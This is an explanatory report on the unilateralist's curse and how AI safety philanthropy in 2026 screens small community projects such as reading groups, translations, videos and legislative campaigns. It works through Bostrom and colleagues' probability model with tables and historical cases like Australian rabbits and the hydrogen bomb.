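# The unilateralist's curse and how funders screen AI safety community projects for harm

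## Small grants, community projects and the ways they can do harm

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field to two research institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2000) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2003), and a small group of private donors. Generative AI brought the subject to wide public attention in the 2020s. Governments and AI companies now employ their own safety researchers, but philanthropy still pays for much of the work.

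Part of that money goes to community projects, such as courses, local groups, camps, videos, translations and events, which grow or inform the field rather than do its research. Anyone can start one without asking the rest of the field, which may be affected by the result. Such projects tend to go ahead too often, because the most optimistic of the people who could start one decides whether it happens. This tendency is called the unilateralist's curse. Grantmakers and their critics disagree about how wary it should make funders of independent organisers.

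### The projects and the people who start them

The simplest type of community project is a local or regional group. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants in this field from 2017, once published a list of applications close to its funding threshold, with fictional details so that nobody could recognise the applicants. One entry is a $50,000 application to run a community-building project in Southeast Asia for a year. Its organisers use social media, local events and classes to find promising people. They have increased active membership from 20 to more than 250 and run ten technical workshops. The group is not real, but the fund's managers wanted to show donors what a marginal grant looked like, so the cost is probably about right.

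Courses vary far more in scale. BlueDot Impact, which teaches online, had trained more than 4,500 professionals, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). At the small end, one applicant on Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors choose which to fund, asked for support to translate BlueDot's AI alignment curriculum into Brazilian Portuguese.

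Outreach projects reach people who have not sought out the field. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to winners of two international mathematics olympiads. The fund's parent body did not approve the grant. The same round included $30,000 for one person's assorted projects in rationality and community building.

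The founders are often individuals or very new groups. In 2024 the people seeking money on Manifund included an organiser of safety events, a maker of videos, and someone who wanted to reach students at a university that, by the applicant's account, had trained close to 20 percent of OpenAI's early employees. None of them needed permission, but many such people need an income. EA Funds, a grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), says that starting something usually means months of uncertain fundraising, when the alternative is a safe job. According to its donor page, *Transformative AI Fund*, a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs at all. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good, and many of the field's funders come out of it.

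### Who pays for them in 2026

A few large donors supply much of the field's money. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, acknowledges that it and its main funding partner, Good Ventures, account for a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy. It also advises more than 20 other donors, and its *Navigating Transformative AI* appeals for founders to start new institutions. But a funder of that size has reason to avoid very small grants, because judging them takes so much staff time relative to the money granted. CEA's *Effective Altruism Grants project update* reports that staff on an early small-grants scheme gave away about £600 per hour worked, compared with an estimated £20,000 per hour at Open Philanthropy.

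The Long-Term Future Fund filled the gap for nine years. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report 327 paid grants and an acceptance rate of 37.4 percent from January 2022 to April 2023. The rate was 50 percent excluding applications that the managers rejected at first sight.

In August 2026 the managers of the LTFF announced that they would step back and close the fund. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the outgoing head's reasons. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began, and now many do. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable. And some of the grants he had been most excited about, such as those to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work bordering on policy advocacy, brought legal or reputational risk for CEA, so over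 time he adjusted which grants he would consider to fit CEA's constraints. He calls this a reasonable trade for CEA to make, but not one he wanted to make himself.

Of the balance of about $3.7 million, roughly $2.8 million goes to existing applications and longtermist projects (those concerned with humanity's long-run future), and the old managers still choose the recipients. The other $0.9 million or so is a seed grant to a successor with a new full-time team, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds chose not to pass on the old name because it attributes the track record to particular people's judgement, which the new team has yet to demonstrate. The successor typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, rarely more than $300,000, and its scope includes field-building. It has promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund, according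 to the charity's *Effective Altruism Funds* page for donors.

Most of the old fund's money is to pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform that the Long-Term Future Fund manager Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026. Donors follow the recommendations of evaluators they trust or pick projects themselves, and an algorithm called the S-Process splits the cost among them. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of contributions was $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, conditional on others matching it, about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Good Ventures, and about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller fund with an overlapping staff. By mid-November, according to Lightcone Commons, the funders had decided the first round's grants. The platform had also begun to take applications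 for a separate Epistemics Fund, which an organisation named Ought sponsors, according to its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the 2025 total at $34.92 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside tally of the 89 recipients, assigns 86 percent of it to AI. Most of these grants go to organisations. Someone with a modest plan and no organisation would more likely apply to grantmaking.ai or ACX Grants. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* reported in July 2026 that grantmaking.ai had opened a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. ACX Grants is a yearly competition open to many kinds of projects, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025*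 (2025) reports that it funded 42 of 654 applications. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing power to people who will work from its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund run funds for donors who want independent advice.

Governments also fund AI safety, but for research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created, at more than £27 million, with typical awards of £50,000 to £1 million. The project doesn't fund work such as translation or group organising.

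When it launched the successor fund, EA Funds cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. It argued that the field has too few organisations to absorb that money. This is the argument for funding many inexperienced founders soon and accepting that most will achieve little.

### Failure, waste and net harm

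A project fails when it does not do what its founder set out to do, for example when a course attracts only four students or a group dissolves by spring. It wastes money when the same sum would have done more good elsewhere. A course can meet its founder's targets and still waste money, if it fills every seat with people who would have learned the same material on another course. A project does net harm when it leaves the world worse than if it had not happened, even ignoring the money spent. For example, a talk that gives officials an alarming and mistaken account of AI may do net harm even if it is well attended and the sponsor is satisfied. In this report, downside risk means the chance of net harm, not the chance of merely losing the grant.

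Both waste and net harm depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is often the hardest thing to know. Suppose a student starts an AI safety group at a university that has none. If nobody else would have started one, even a mediocre group may add something. But if a more experienced organiser was planning to start one the next autumn and drops the plan because a group already exists, the university ends up with a mediocre group instead of a better one.

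The other possible uses of a funder's money also matter. CEA thought the money for its early scheme would otherwise probably have gone into a later Open Philanthropy grant, so it compared the scheme's costs and benefits with what that grant might have achieved. The founder's alternatives matter too. If the founder will go ahead with savings or another donor's money, refusing the grant saves the funder's money but prevents none of the harm.

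The usual way to combine such possibilities is to calculate expected value, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the products. In an invented example, a regional group receives a $50,000 grant, and good and harm are measured by what a donor would pay to bring them about or prevent them. The group has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $1,000,000, perhaps by drawing in several good researchers who would have gone elsewhere. It also has some chance of doing $1,200,000 worth of harm. Otherwise the grant has no effect.

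| Chance of the damage | Expected value before the cost | Expected value after the $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| 10% | −$20,000 | −$70,000 |

If there is no chance of damage, this is a good grant, even though it has a nine in ten chance of achieving nothing. If the chance of damage is 5 percent, the group still does more good than harm on average. A funder has better uses for the money, but a volunteer who needs no funding should go ahead. Above one chance in twelve, the expected value is negative even before counting the cost, so at 10 percent nobody should start the project, paid or not.

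EA Funds describes its new fund as tolerant of failure, and expects "the occasional home run" to make up for most grants returning little. This reasoning comes from venture capital, where an investor can lose no more than the stake. It applies to grants in the first row of the table. A single project in the other rows can do damage many times the size of the grant, so the funder needs some idea of how likely that is before the chance of a rare success can justify funding it.

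Evaluators have little evidence and little time. Campos and Schiff note that some of the field's concerns may only materialize in the future, which limits feedback on which strategies work. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports that evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, himself included, each had a nominal 30 hours to review more than 200 applications in 2026. That is about nine minutes per application, though he says he has sometimes spent several times the allowance. Nobody can distinguish a 5 percent chance of serious damage from a 10 percent chance in nine minutes, and even a week might not be enough.

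### The dispute over caution

People who favour caution argue that a young field is easy to damage. It has few spokesmen, so one organiser's talk may be a student's or official's only contact with the subject, and a bad first impression hurts everyone who comes later with something better. On this view, independent founders should seek others' agreement before starting, and funders with doubts should decline. Declining does no visible harm, which makes it tempting to an evaluator who is short of time. Astral Codex Ten admits that it turned down great ideas in 2025, partly because it had not evaluated them deeply enough to feel comfortable with them.

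Others complain that funders have become too cautious. Mowshowitz expects new donors, left to themselves, to give much of their money to bureaucratic, conservative regranting organisations. These organisations worry about negative selection, meaning that the projects still seeking money may be those other funders sensibly refused. They also make correlated mistakes, so small and unusual opportunities go unfunded. Lightcone Commons accuses funders of policing grantees' associations and reputations because they care more about good publicity than results. Both have a stake, since one runs the platform and the other evaluates for it. However, the head of the Long-Term Future Fund, a more cautious institution, gave a similar account of his own position and had less of a stake.

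The growth in funders matters to both camps. In 2017 a founder had few places to apply, and one or two refusals could end a project. In 2026 a founder has perhaps ten, and no participant in Lightcone Commons can block another's grant. Manifund goes further by giving individual regrantors their own budgets. It lists $150,000 in bridge funding for Lyptus Research, a Sydney research group, all from one regrantor, who credits his colleagues with much of his view. Coefficient Giving says it welcomes other donors because they can correct its blind spots and make bets it would not. But having more funders also means that a founder whom nine turn down can go ahead if the tenth likes the plan.

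## The unilateralist's curse and its arithmetic

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a formula for the probability that at least one of several founders or funders will misjudge a harmful plan and let it go ahead. An earlier version circulated as a working paper in 2013.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" calls a case a unilateralist situation when each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the other members do. In one invented example, any of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen consider it and decide against it. One estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the Earth's average temperature drops by almost one degree. All twenty nations may have been equally careful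 and well-meaning, and the one that acted did so because it had the highest estimate of the net benefit.

### The model

Suppose that N agents are considering the same initiative. Its true value V* is positive if it would serve the common good and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*, so each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus an independent random error d, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If at least one agent acts, the total value is V*, no matter which agents act or how many.

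Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors, which means that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. An agent acts when V* + d is above zero, or in other words when d is larger than −V*. The rest takes three steps:

- One agent acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and refrains with probability F(−V*).
- Because the errors are independent, all N agents refrain with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N.
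- At least one agent therefore acts with probability P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

To put numbers in, Bostrom and colleagues give the errors a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of errors then lie between −1 and 1. Take an initiative with V* = −1. An agent goes ahead only by overestimating it by more than 1, and F(1) is about 0.841, so a single agent makes that mistake about 16 percent of the time. Two agents both refrain with probability 0.841 × 0.841, or 0.708, which leaves a 29 percent chance that at least one acts. For four agents the chance is 50 percent, and for five it is 58 percent. (The paper has the probability passing 50 percent at four agents. The exact figure there is 49.9 percent.)

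The table gives the chance that at least one agent acts, for other true values and other numbers of agents.

| True value V* | 1 agent | 4 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 37% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 97% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | over 99% |
| +0.5 | 69% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| +1 | 84% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the twenty nations faced a sulphate programme with a true value of −1, the chance that all of them would hold back would be about 3 percent. As N grows, the probability of a mistaken launch approaches certainty, because each added nation multiplies the chance that all hold back by the same number below 1. The only exception is when errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error could not make it look good.

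The first column of the table gives the initiative's value as a multiple of the typical error in agents' estimates, so −1 means that the harm is as large as a typical error. Accuracy therefore matters as much as the number of agents. If the five agents investigated further and halved their errors, the same initiative would move from the second row to the first, and the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 58 percent to 11 percent. If they judged in a hurry and doubled their errors, the chance would rise to 84 percent. An evaluator with nine minutes for each application is probably closer to the hurried case.

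With five agents, the expected damage is greatest when V* is close to −1. Slightly harmful projects nearly always go ahead but do little damage. Disastrous projects usually look disastrous to everyone, so the five rarely include anyone willing to start one. Most of the expected loss comes from projects in between, which are bad enough to matter but not so bad that every reasonable person can see it.

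### Why good projects are hardly affected

The same rule of acting on any positive estimate does almost no damage to good projects, because a good project fails to happen only if every agent wrongly judges it to be negative, whereas a bad project goes ahead if just one agent wrongly judges it to be positive. With V* = +1 and five agents, each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly holding back, and the chance that all five do so is about one in ten thousand. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the expected value as V*(1 − F(−V*)^N), which is close to V* for positive initiatives, and therefore concentrates on negative ones.

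A larger group is better at making sure that good projects happen. A lone agent misses one in six projects worth +1, while five agents miss almost none. Whether more potential founders do good or harm overall therefore depends on the mix of projects they consider, as a few invented mixes show. Suppose first that half of the projects are worth +1 and the other half −1. One agent who acts on any positive estimate produces an average value of 0.34 per project considered. Two agents produce the same average, because the second agent adds as many good projects as bad ones. The average then falls to 0.21 for five agents and 0.02 for twenty.

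Now suppose that nine plans in ten are good. One agent produces an average of 0.74 per plan and five agents produce 0.84, even though the five also start more of the bad plans. Five agents do better than one once just under three quarters of the plans are good. The curse is still present, since the five launch most of the harmful plans and would do better if they could recognise them, but it does less damage than a single decision-maker's excessive caution. People who believe that most proposals in a field are sound can accept the formula and still want more founders and funders.

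The model also leaves out duplication. If five agents evaluate a project whose true value is +1, about four will want to start it. Bostrom and colleagues count its value once, which is right for the release of a secret or an aerosol programme. But if four competing reading groups start at one university, counting the value once ignores the time and money spent on the three extra groups.

### What the result does not need

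All the agents in the model want what is best for everyone, and they disagree only about whether the initiative would achieve it. This is the main reason the result surprises people, since the usual explanation for a harmful project is that someone stood to gain from it. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interest can make matters worse, either because what benefits the agent harms others or because the agent overestimates the private benefit. Both could apply to a founder who hopes to draw a salary from a project, but the 58 percent figure does not depend on either.

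The result also does not require anyone to be an optimist by temperament. The errors in the model are symmetric around zero, so each agent is as likely to underestimate an initiative as to overestimate it, and the group's average estimate is right in the long run. The bias arises because a single large enough overestimate starts the project, while agents who underestimate it do nothing and so have no effect. A field can therefore contain too many bad projects even if none of its founders tends to exaggerate the value of their plans.

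Real founders may also be biased. If they tend toward optimism, even one of them may be likely to start a harmful project, but the number of founders doesn't cause that problem. If they tend toward pessimism, their bias counteracts the effect of having more founders. Suppose that everyone underestimates every project by half a standard deviation on average. With V* = −1, the chance that at least one of five agents acts falls from 58 percent to 29 percent. With twenty agents, it is 75 percent. Pessimism therefore means that the curse takes more agents to appear, but doesn't prevent it, although Bostrom and colleagues grant that the two effects could roughly cancel for some group sizes. They think such cases may be rare.

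The result requires a group of people who can each act alone, estimates that are at least partly independent, and a decision rule under which each person takes their own estimate at face value. Someone who considers that they may be the only one of twenty with a positive estimate is no longer following that rule. Under the proposed principle of conformity, agents would become less ready to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias.

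### Rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a clear case of unilateral action with a bad result. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people were in a position to introduce them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two sent from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The case fits the model because many people could have introduced rabbits, one person's favourable estimate was enough for it to happen, and the harm fell on everyone else.

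Later genetic work confirms Austin's role but complicates the lesson. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the DNA of 187 rabbits from Australia, Tasmania, New Zealand, Britain and France. They found that nearly all of the mainland Australian rabbits in their sample descended from a single introduction, which they traced to the part of south-west England where Austin's family had caught his rabbits. Yet historical records show more than 90 importations before 1859, at least 30 percent of them reported as releases into the wild, and none started an invasion. Those earlier animals were mostly domestic. Austin's consignment included wild rabbits, and Alves and colleagues argue that this ancestry made their descendants better suited to Australia. The spread of pasture, the killing of predators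 and other changes in the landscape may also have helped.

Many settlers imported rabbits before Austin did, and little harm followed, so this isn't a case of one settler going ahead after dozens had weighed the risk and declined. The model also requires every version of the initiative to have the same value, but releasing tame rabbits was nearly harmless and releasing wild ones was a disaster. Narrowing the initiative to "release wild rabbits" solves that problem, but Austin is the only person on record as having done so on the mainland, and nobody knows how many others considered it and decided against it. The case is better evidence that a record of harmless attempts can make a dangerous one look safe. By 1859 there had been some ninety importations without a catastrophe, and anyone looking at that record could reasonably have thought the next one safe. Few people at the time would have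 thought to ask whether the rabbits were wild or tame.

The hydrogen bomb fits the model better in one respect, because several parties had each decided to hold back before another party published. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how the weapon worked until the late 1970s, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. They worked out the mechanism and published it because they concluded that the benefit of public scrutiny outweighed the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

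The magazine's decision shows who gets to decide, but it is less useful as proof that such decisions turn out badly. Bostrom and colleagues say that it may be too soon to judge. The governments also had their own reasons for keeping the secret, so their silence is weak evidence that publication was against the common good.

### Why irreversibility makes it worse

Each government could have revealed the design on any day in the decades before *The Progressive* published it, but none could make it secret again afterwards. A decision not to take an irreversible action lasts only until somebody changes their mind.

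Bostrom and colleagues give an example of such a change of mind. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in other scientists, which Bostrom and colleagues say set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later came to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He therefore left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the weapon, but he couldn't take back the idea he had shared.

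If an initiative is reversible, the most optimistic agent's judgement decides what happens only until the results come in. Suppose that five agents face an initiative with V* = −1 and that, if one of them starts it, the others can stop it after it has done a tenth of its potential damage. The expected loss is then 0.06 instead of 0.58. The others can use evidence that didn't exist when the founder decided, so the group gets a second, better-informed decision, which an irreversible initiative wouldn't allow.

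Even when an initiative can be reversed, the group spends resources on undoing it, and if the harm is hard to see, much of it may happen before anyone notices. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a tug-of-war, in which agents who disagree keep starting and stopping the same thing. Other initiatives are reversible in principle but hopeless to reverse in practice. Australians have built rabbit-proof fences and released the myxoma virus to kill rabbits, but the animals still cost the country's farmers an estimated $200 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*.

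### How it differs from three similar ideas

The winner's curse, from auction theory, has the same mathematics. Suppose that five companies bid for an oil field worth $10 million to any of them, and that their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million. The highest estimate will average about $11.2 million, so if each company bids its estimate, the winner will overpay by about $1.2 million on average. The overpayment grows with the number of bidders. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes the winner as the bidder whose partial estimate is the most overly optimistic. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their estimate. The unilateralist's curse differs in the agents' aims and in who bears the loss. A bidder wants a bargain and bears the loss itself, which gives it a strong reason to learn. A well-meaning founder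 wants to benefit everyone, but everyone shares the loss, and the founder may never find out about it. A bidder also knows that its rivals stopped bidding, while a founder may have no idea that ten other people thought of the project first and dropped it.

The unilateralist's curse is consistent with the Condorcet jury theorem, even though the theorem implies that larger groups make better decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the conditions. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, the voters judge independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows (for odd numbers, which avoid ties). For example, each of the five agents judges the initiative with V* = −1 correctly 84 percent of the time. If they vote, a majority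 wrongly approves it in about 3 percent of cases. If any one of them can act alone, it goes ahead in 58 percent. The agents have the same information in both cases, but the vote depends on the median estimate, whereas unilateral action depends on the most optimistic one.

Independence also affects the two results in opposite ways. The encyclopedia warns that voters who never influence one another may still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Shared errors weaken the majority, since extra voters add less information, but they also weaken the curse, since extra agents add fewer chances of an unusual misjudgement. If half of the variance in the five agents' errors came from a common source, the chance that at least one acts on the harmful initiative would fall from 58 percent to about 41 percent, roughly the same as for three fully independent agents. If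 they shared the whole error, they would all act or all refrain, and voting and unilateral action would both go wrong 16 percent of the time.

In ordinary collective-action problems, such as overfishing or pollution, people can agree on the facts and still produce a bad result. A factory owner may dump waste into a river knowing that the town would be better off if nobody did, because the owner keeps the savings while other people bear most of the harm. Information alone won't help, so the usual remedies, such as fines, quotas and treaties, change what people stand to gain or lose. In the unilateralist's curse, the agents already want the same thing, and they lack better information. Their shared goal also makes a good solution more stable. If every factory owner agreed to stop polluting, each would still profit from cheating, but the 2013 working paper notes that when agents share a single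 goal and adopt the strategy that is best for them all to follow, none of them can expect to do better by departing from it.

The two problems often occur together. A country considering releasing aerosols may misjudge the effect on the world and also care more about its own harvest than its neighbours'. Armstrong points out that institutions built for one problem can relieve the other. States hold long negotiations over pollution limits because their interests conflict, but the negotiations also make them share information and compare their estimates of costs and benefits. He therefore expects societies to keep the curse manageable in many situations, and to be most exposed where they have not yet built such protections.

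## Which community projects the curse applies to

In a footnote to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that one of their own examples, Galileo, may not fit the model. He looks like a typical unilateralist because he promoted the view that the Earth moves round the Sun against the wishes of the Catholic Church. But it is unclear whether many other people could have done the same, and some of those involved may not have cared only about the common good. The same doubts arise about a student who starts a reading group or a campaigner who writes to a senator. If the model doesn't describe their situation, the 58 percent chance of a mistaken launch by five agents doesn't apply to them.

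### What the model assumes

The model assumes that several people could each start the same initiative, and that it goes ahead if any one of them does. It also assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever starts it, and that its effects fall on everyone. The agents' errors are independent, and none of them infers anything from the others' inaction. Irreversibility makes a mistake worse, though it isn't strictly a premise of the model.

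A count of the people able to start a project can understate how many have effectively considered it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they once judged the idea to be bad and so never developed the means. For example, a former legislative aide who thinks it too early to lobby about AI will not keep up the contacts that lobbying needs. Five years later, a count of the people able to run a campaign would leave out the aide and include mostly people who always liked the idea. Those people may wrongly think that most informed people agree with them.

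One actor is enough to cause the full effect when something can happen only once, like the publication of a secret. The effect of most community projects depends on how much similar activity already exists. A tenth talk on AI safety in a city that already has nine a year changes little, whereas a city's first talk may matter a good deal.

The curse assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on who founds it, and this assumption fails more often than any of the others. Two people can teach the same syllabus to the same students with opposite results. The curse gets worse if the most capable people also see the dangers most clearly, because they will hold back and the people who go ahead will be less able than average. It gets milder if ability makes people confident, because the most optimistic founder may then also be the best one, and may do good with a project that would be harmful if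 an average founder ran it. Nobody has good evidence about which pattern is more common among organisers.

How much founders should infer from other people's inaction depends on why the others didn't act. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and a founder whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 judges its value to be positive. The project then has an 84 percent chance of being good. If the founder learns that four equally competent people considered it and each judged it harmful, the chance drops below 1 percent. But if the founder learns only that the four didn't start it, and each had a one in twenty chance of ever considering it, the chance drops only to 82 percent.

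*The Unilateralist's Curse: An Explanation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises founders to assume that somebody has probably already thought of their idea and to ask why that person didn't pursue it. This is good advice for ideas that are obvious and easy to carry out, but most others usually go unpursued because nobody had the time. A commenter adds that people need something like activation energy before they act, so they tend not to pursue projects they consider only slightly good. If so, inaction is weaker evidence of harm than the model implies.

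### Four projects

The table applies these premises to four kinds of community project. The entries are judgements, and particular cases will differ.

| | University reading group | First translation of core texts | Popular video channel | Campaign aimed at legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could many people start it? | Yes | Yes, with machine translation | Many could start, few would succeed | Several organisations |
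| Is one start enough? | Only at that university | Yes, if people read it | No | Often |
| Is the value the same whoever does it? | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Are the errors independent? | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Does it affect everyone? | Rarely | Most readers of that language | Yes, if it spreads widely | Yes, in that country |
| Is it hard to undo? | No | Yes, once its terms catch on | Partly | Yes |
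| Does others' inaction mean much? | Very little | Sometimes | Very little | Often |
| Strength of the curse | Weak | Moderate to strong | Weak | Strong |

A reading group meets the curse's condition that many people could start one, but hardly any of the others. Its quality depends on who leads it, and its effects rarely extend beyond the university. A student who hasn't started one has probably never considered it. A slightly harmful group does limited damage because it is easy to close, often at the end of term. A poor group may still displace a better one, but this can happen with only two potential organisers, even if neither has misjudged the value of having a group. A founder worried about this only needs to ask whether anyone else is planning one.

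Translation comes much closer to the model, because the first translator chooses the words that later writers may have to use. Benjamin Todd, who helped lead early efforts to promote effective altruism in the West, makes the best-known case for caution. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* (2018), he says that a year of research on China had made him very cautious about translating the movement's materials into Chinese or doing broad outreach there. He thinks many of his arguments apply to other languages. He worries that mass outreach in a new language creates irreversible lock-in, and gives the example of a possible Chinese term for "existential risk" that is very close to the name of a computer game.

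Todd's essay also shows unusually clearly how a decision not to act can inform others. He could have supported a translation himself, since he spoke basic Chinese, had lived in China for almost a year and was overseeing the funding of someone to work full-time on the subject. He decided against it and published his reasons, so a later translator can check whether they still hold instead of guessing why nobody had done the work.

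Since then, the number of people who could produce a first translation has grown greatly. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used to pay individual translators for such work. Rose and Waldmann (2022), in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, asked for applicants to translate material on AI safety and related subjects. The programme made around 40 grants, mostly to part-time translators working in one language, before the funder ended it in November 2023 in favour of full-time translators. Now a translator may not need to know the language. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes how one person used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to translate a long essay on AI risk into 17 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Latvian. The person was fluent in Dutch, could more or less read Spanish, and called the rest a big leap of faith.

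In the model, going from two potential translators to twenty raises the chance that someone publishes a harmful translation worth −1 from 29 percent to 97 percent. In practice the change is probably smaller. A machine translation on an obscure website doesn't determine which terms people use, and easier translation also makes a bad version easier to replace. The premise that one published translation is enough to cause the harm holds mainly for versions that many people will see, such as a printed book, an official course or the text that a national group recommends, and few people can publish those even now.

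*Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content* argues the opposite, that machine translations may be worth publishing even though they will often contain mistakes. Most people outside the English-speaking world currently depend on local elites to decide which ideas deserve attention, and cheap translation would let them judge for themselves. If so, the average translation is beneficial, and having more translators does good. Todd and the advocates of machine translation disagree mainly about how long the effects of a bad first translation last. Todd's argument has little force in a language where the field's vocabulary is already settled, even if most of the texts remain untranslated.

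Almost anyone can post a video about AI risk, but few people have the skills to attract a large audience, so the premise that a project has equal value whoever does it fails badly. A channel also usually grows over months or years, so its maker can see how people react to early videos before millions watch the later ones. For a channel whose success depends on one person, the relevant figure is the 16 percent chance that a single agent misjudges a plan worth −1. That chance may be high enough to worry about, because a popular channel multiplies one person's error, but it doesn't rise as more people consider making videos.

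The exception is a single message that anyone could send without permission and that might spread quickly. *The Unilateralist's Curse: An Explanation* gives the example of publicly shouting that AI will kill everyone. When very few people said this publicly, one dramatic video could have shaped how an audience saw the whole field. Such warnings are now common, so one more has much less effect.

The curse applies best to campaigns aimed at legislators. Several organisations could run one, and a legislator may treat an exaggerated or mistaken briefing as the view of everyone worried about AI. Repealing a law also usually takes longer than cancelling a course. The people who hold back are often professionals who have considered the campaign and can explain what is wrong with it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the idea to ten imaginary organisations that all want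 to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. In difficult cases, each has a 90 percent chance of judging correctly whether a proposed action would help. If the action would do harm and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly supports it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

Even for campaigns to influence legislation, some of the curse's premises hold only partly. Legislators give more weight to some groups than others, so the value of a campaign depends on who runs it. Rival groups can brief the same legislators and contradict a bad argument before a vote, which makes the early stages of a campaign easier to reverse than the law it aims for. In a country whose legislators already hear from dozens of groups about AI, an additional campaign has less effect than the first one did.

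### Errors that people share

Shared errors weaken the curse, and people who attend the same conferences probably have some errors in common. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents' information is likely not independent, and that agents may not know how many others there are. The table gives the chance that at least one agent starts an initiative worth −1. The correlation is the proportion of the variance in the agents' errors that comes from a common source, such as an influential essay.

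| Correlation between errors | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 47% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% |

The curse weakens gradually as the correlation between agents' judgments rises. At a correlation of 0.5, a group of twenty agents is still four times as likely as a single agent to start the project, so moderate agreement within a community is a poor reason to dismiss the curse.

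Shared errors also make the whole group more likely to miss a good project. For five agents and a project worth +1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of this from almost nothing to about 1.5 percent, and identical errors raise it to 16 percent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, gives an example with two agents who are each right 80 percent of the time. If a mistake by either one causes a loss, the loss occurs 36 percent of the time when their errors are independent and 20 percent when they are fully shared. If the loss requires both to be wrong, the figures are 4 percent and 20 percent. Harmful projects resemble the first case because one mistaken agent can start them, and missed good projects resemble the second because everyone has to be wrong.

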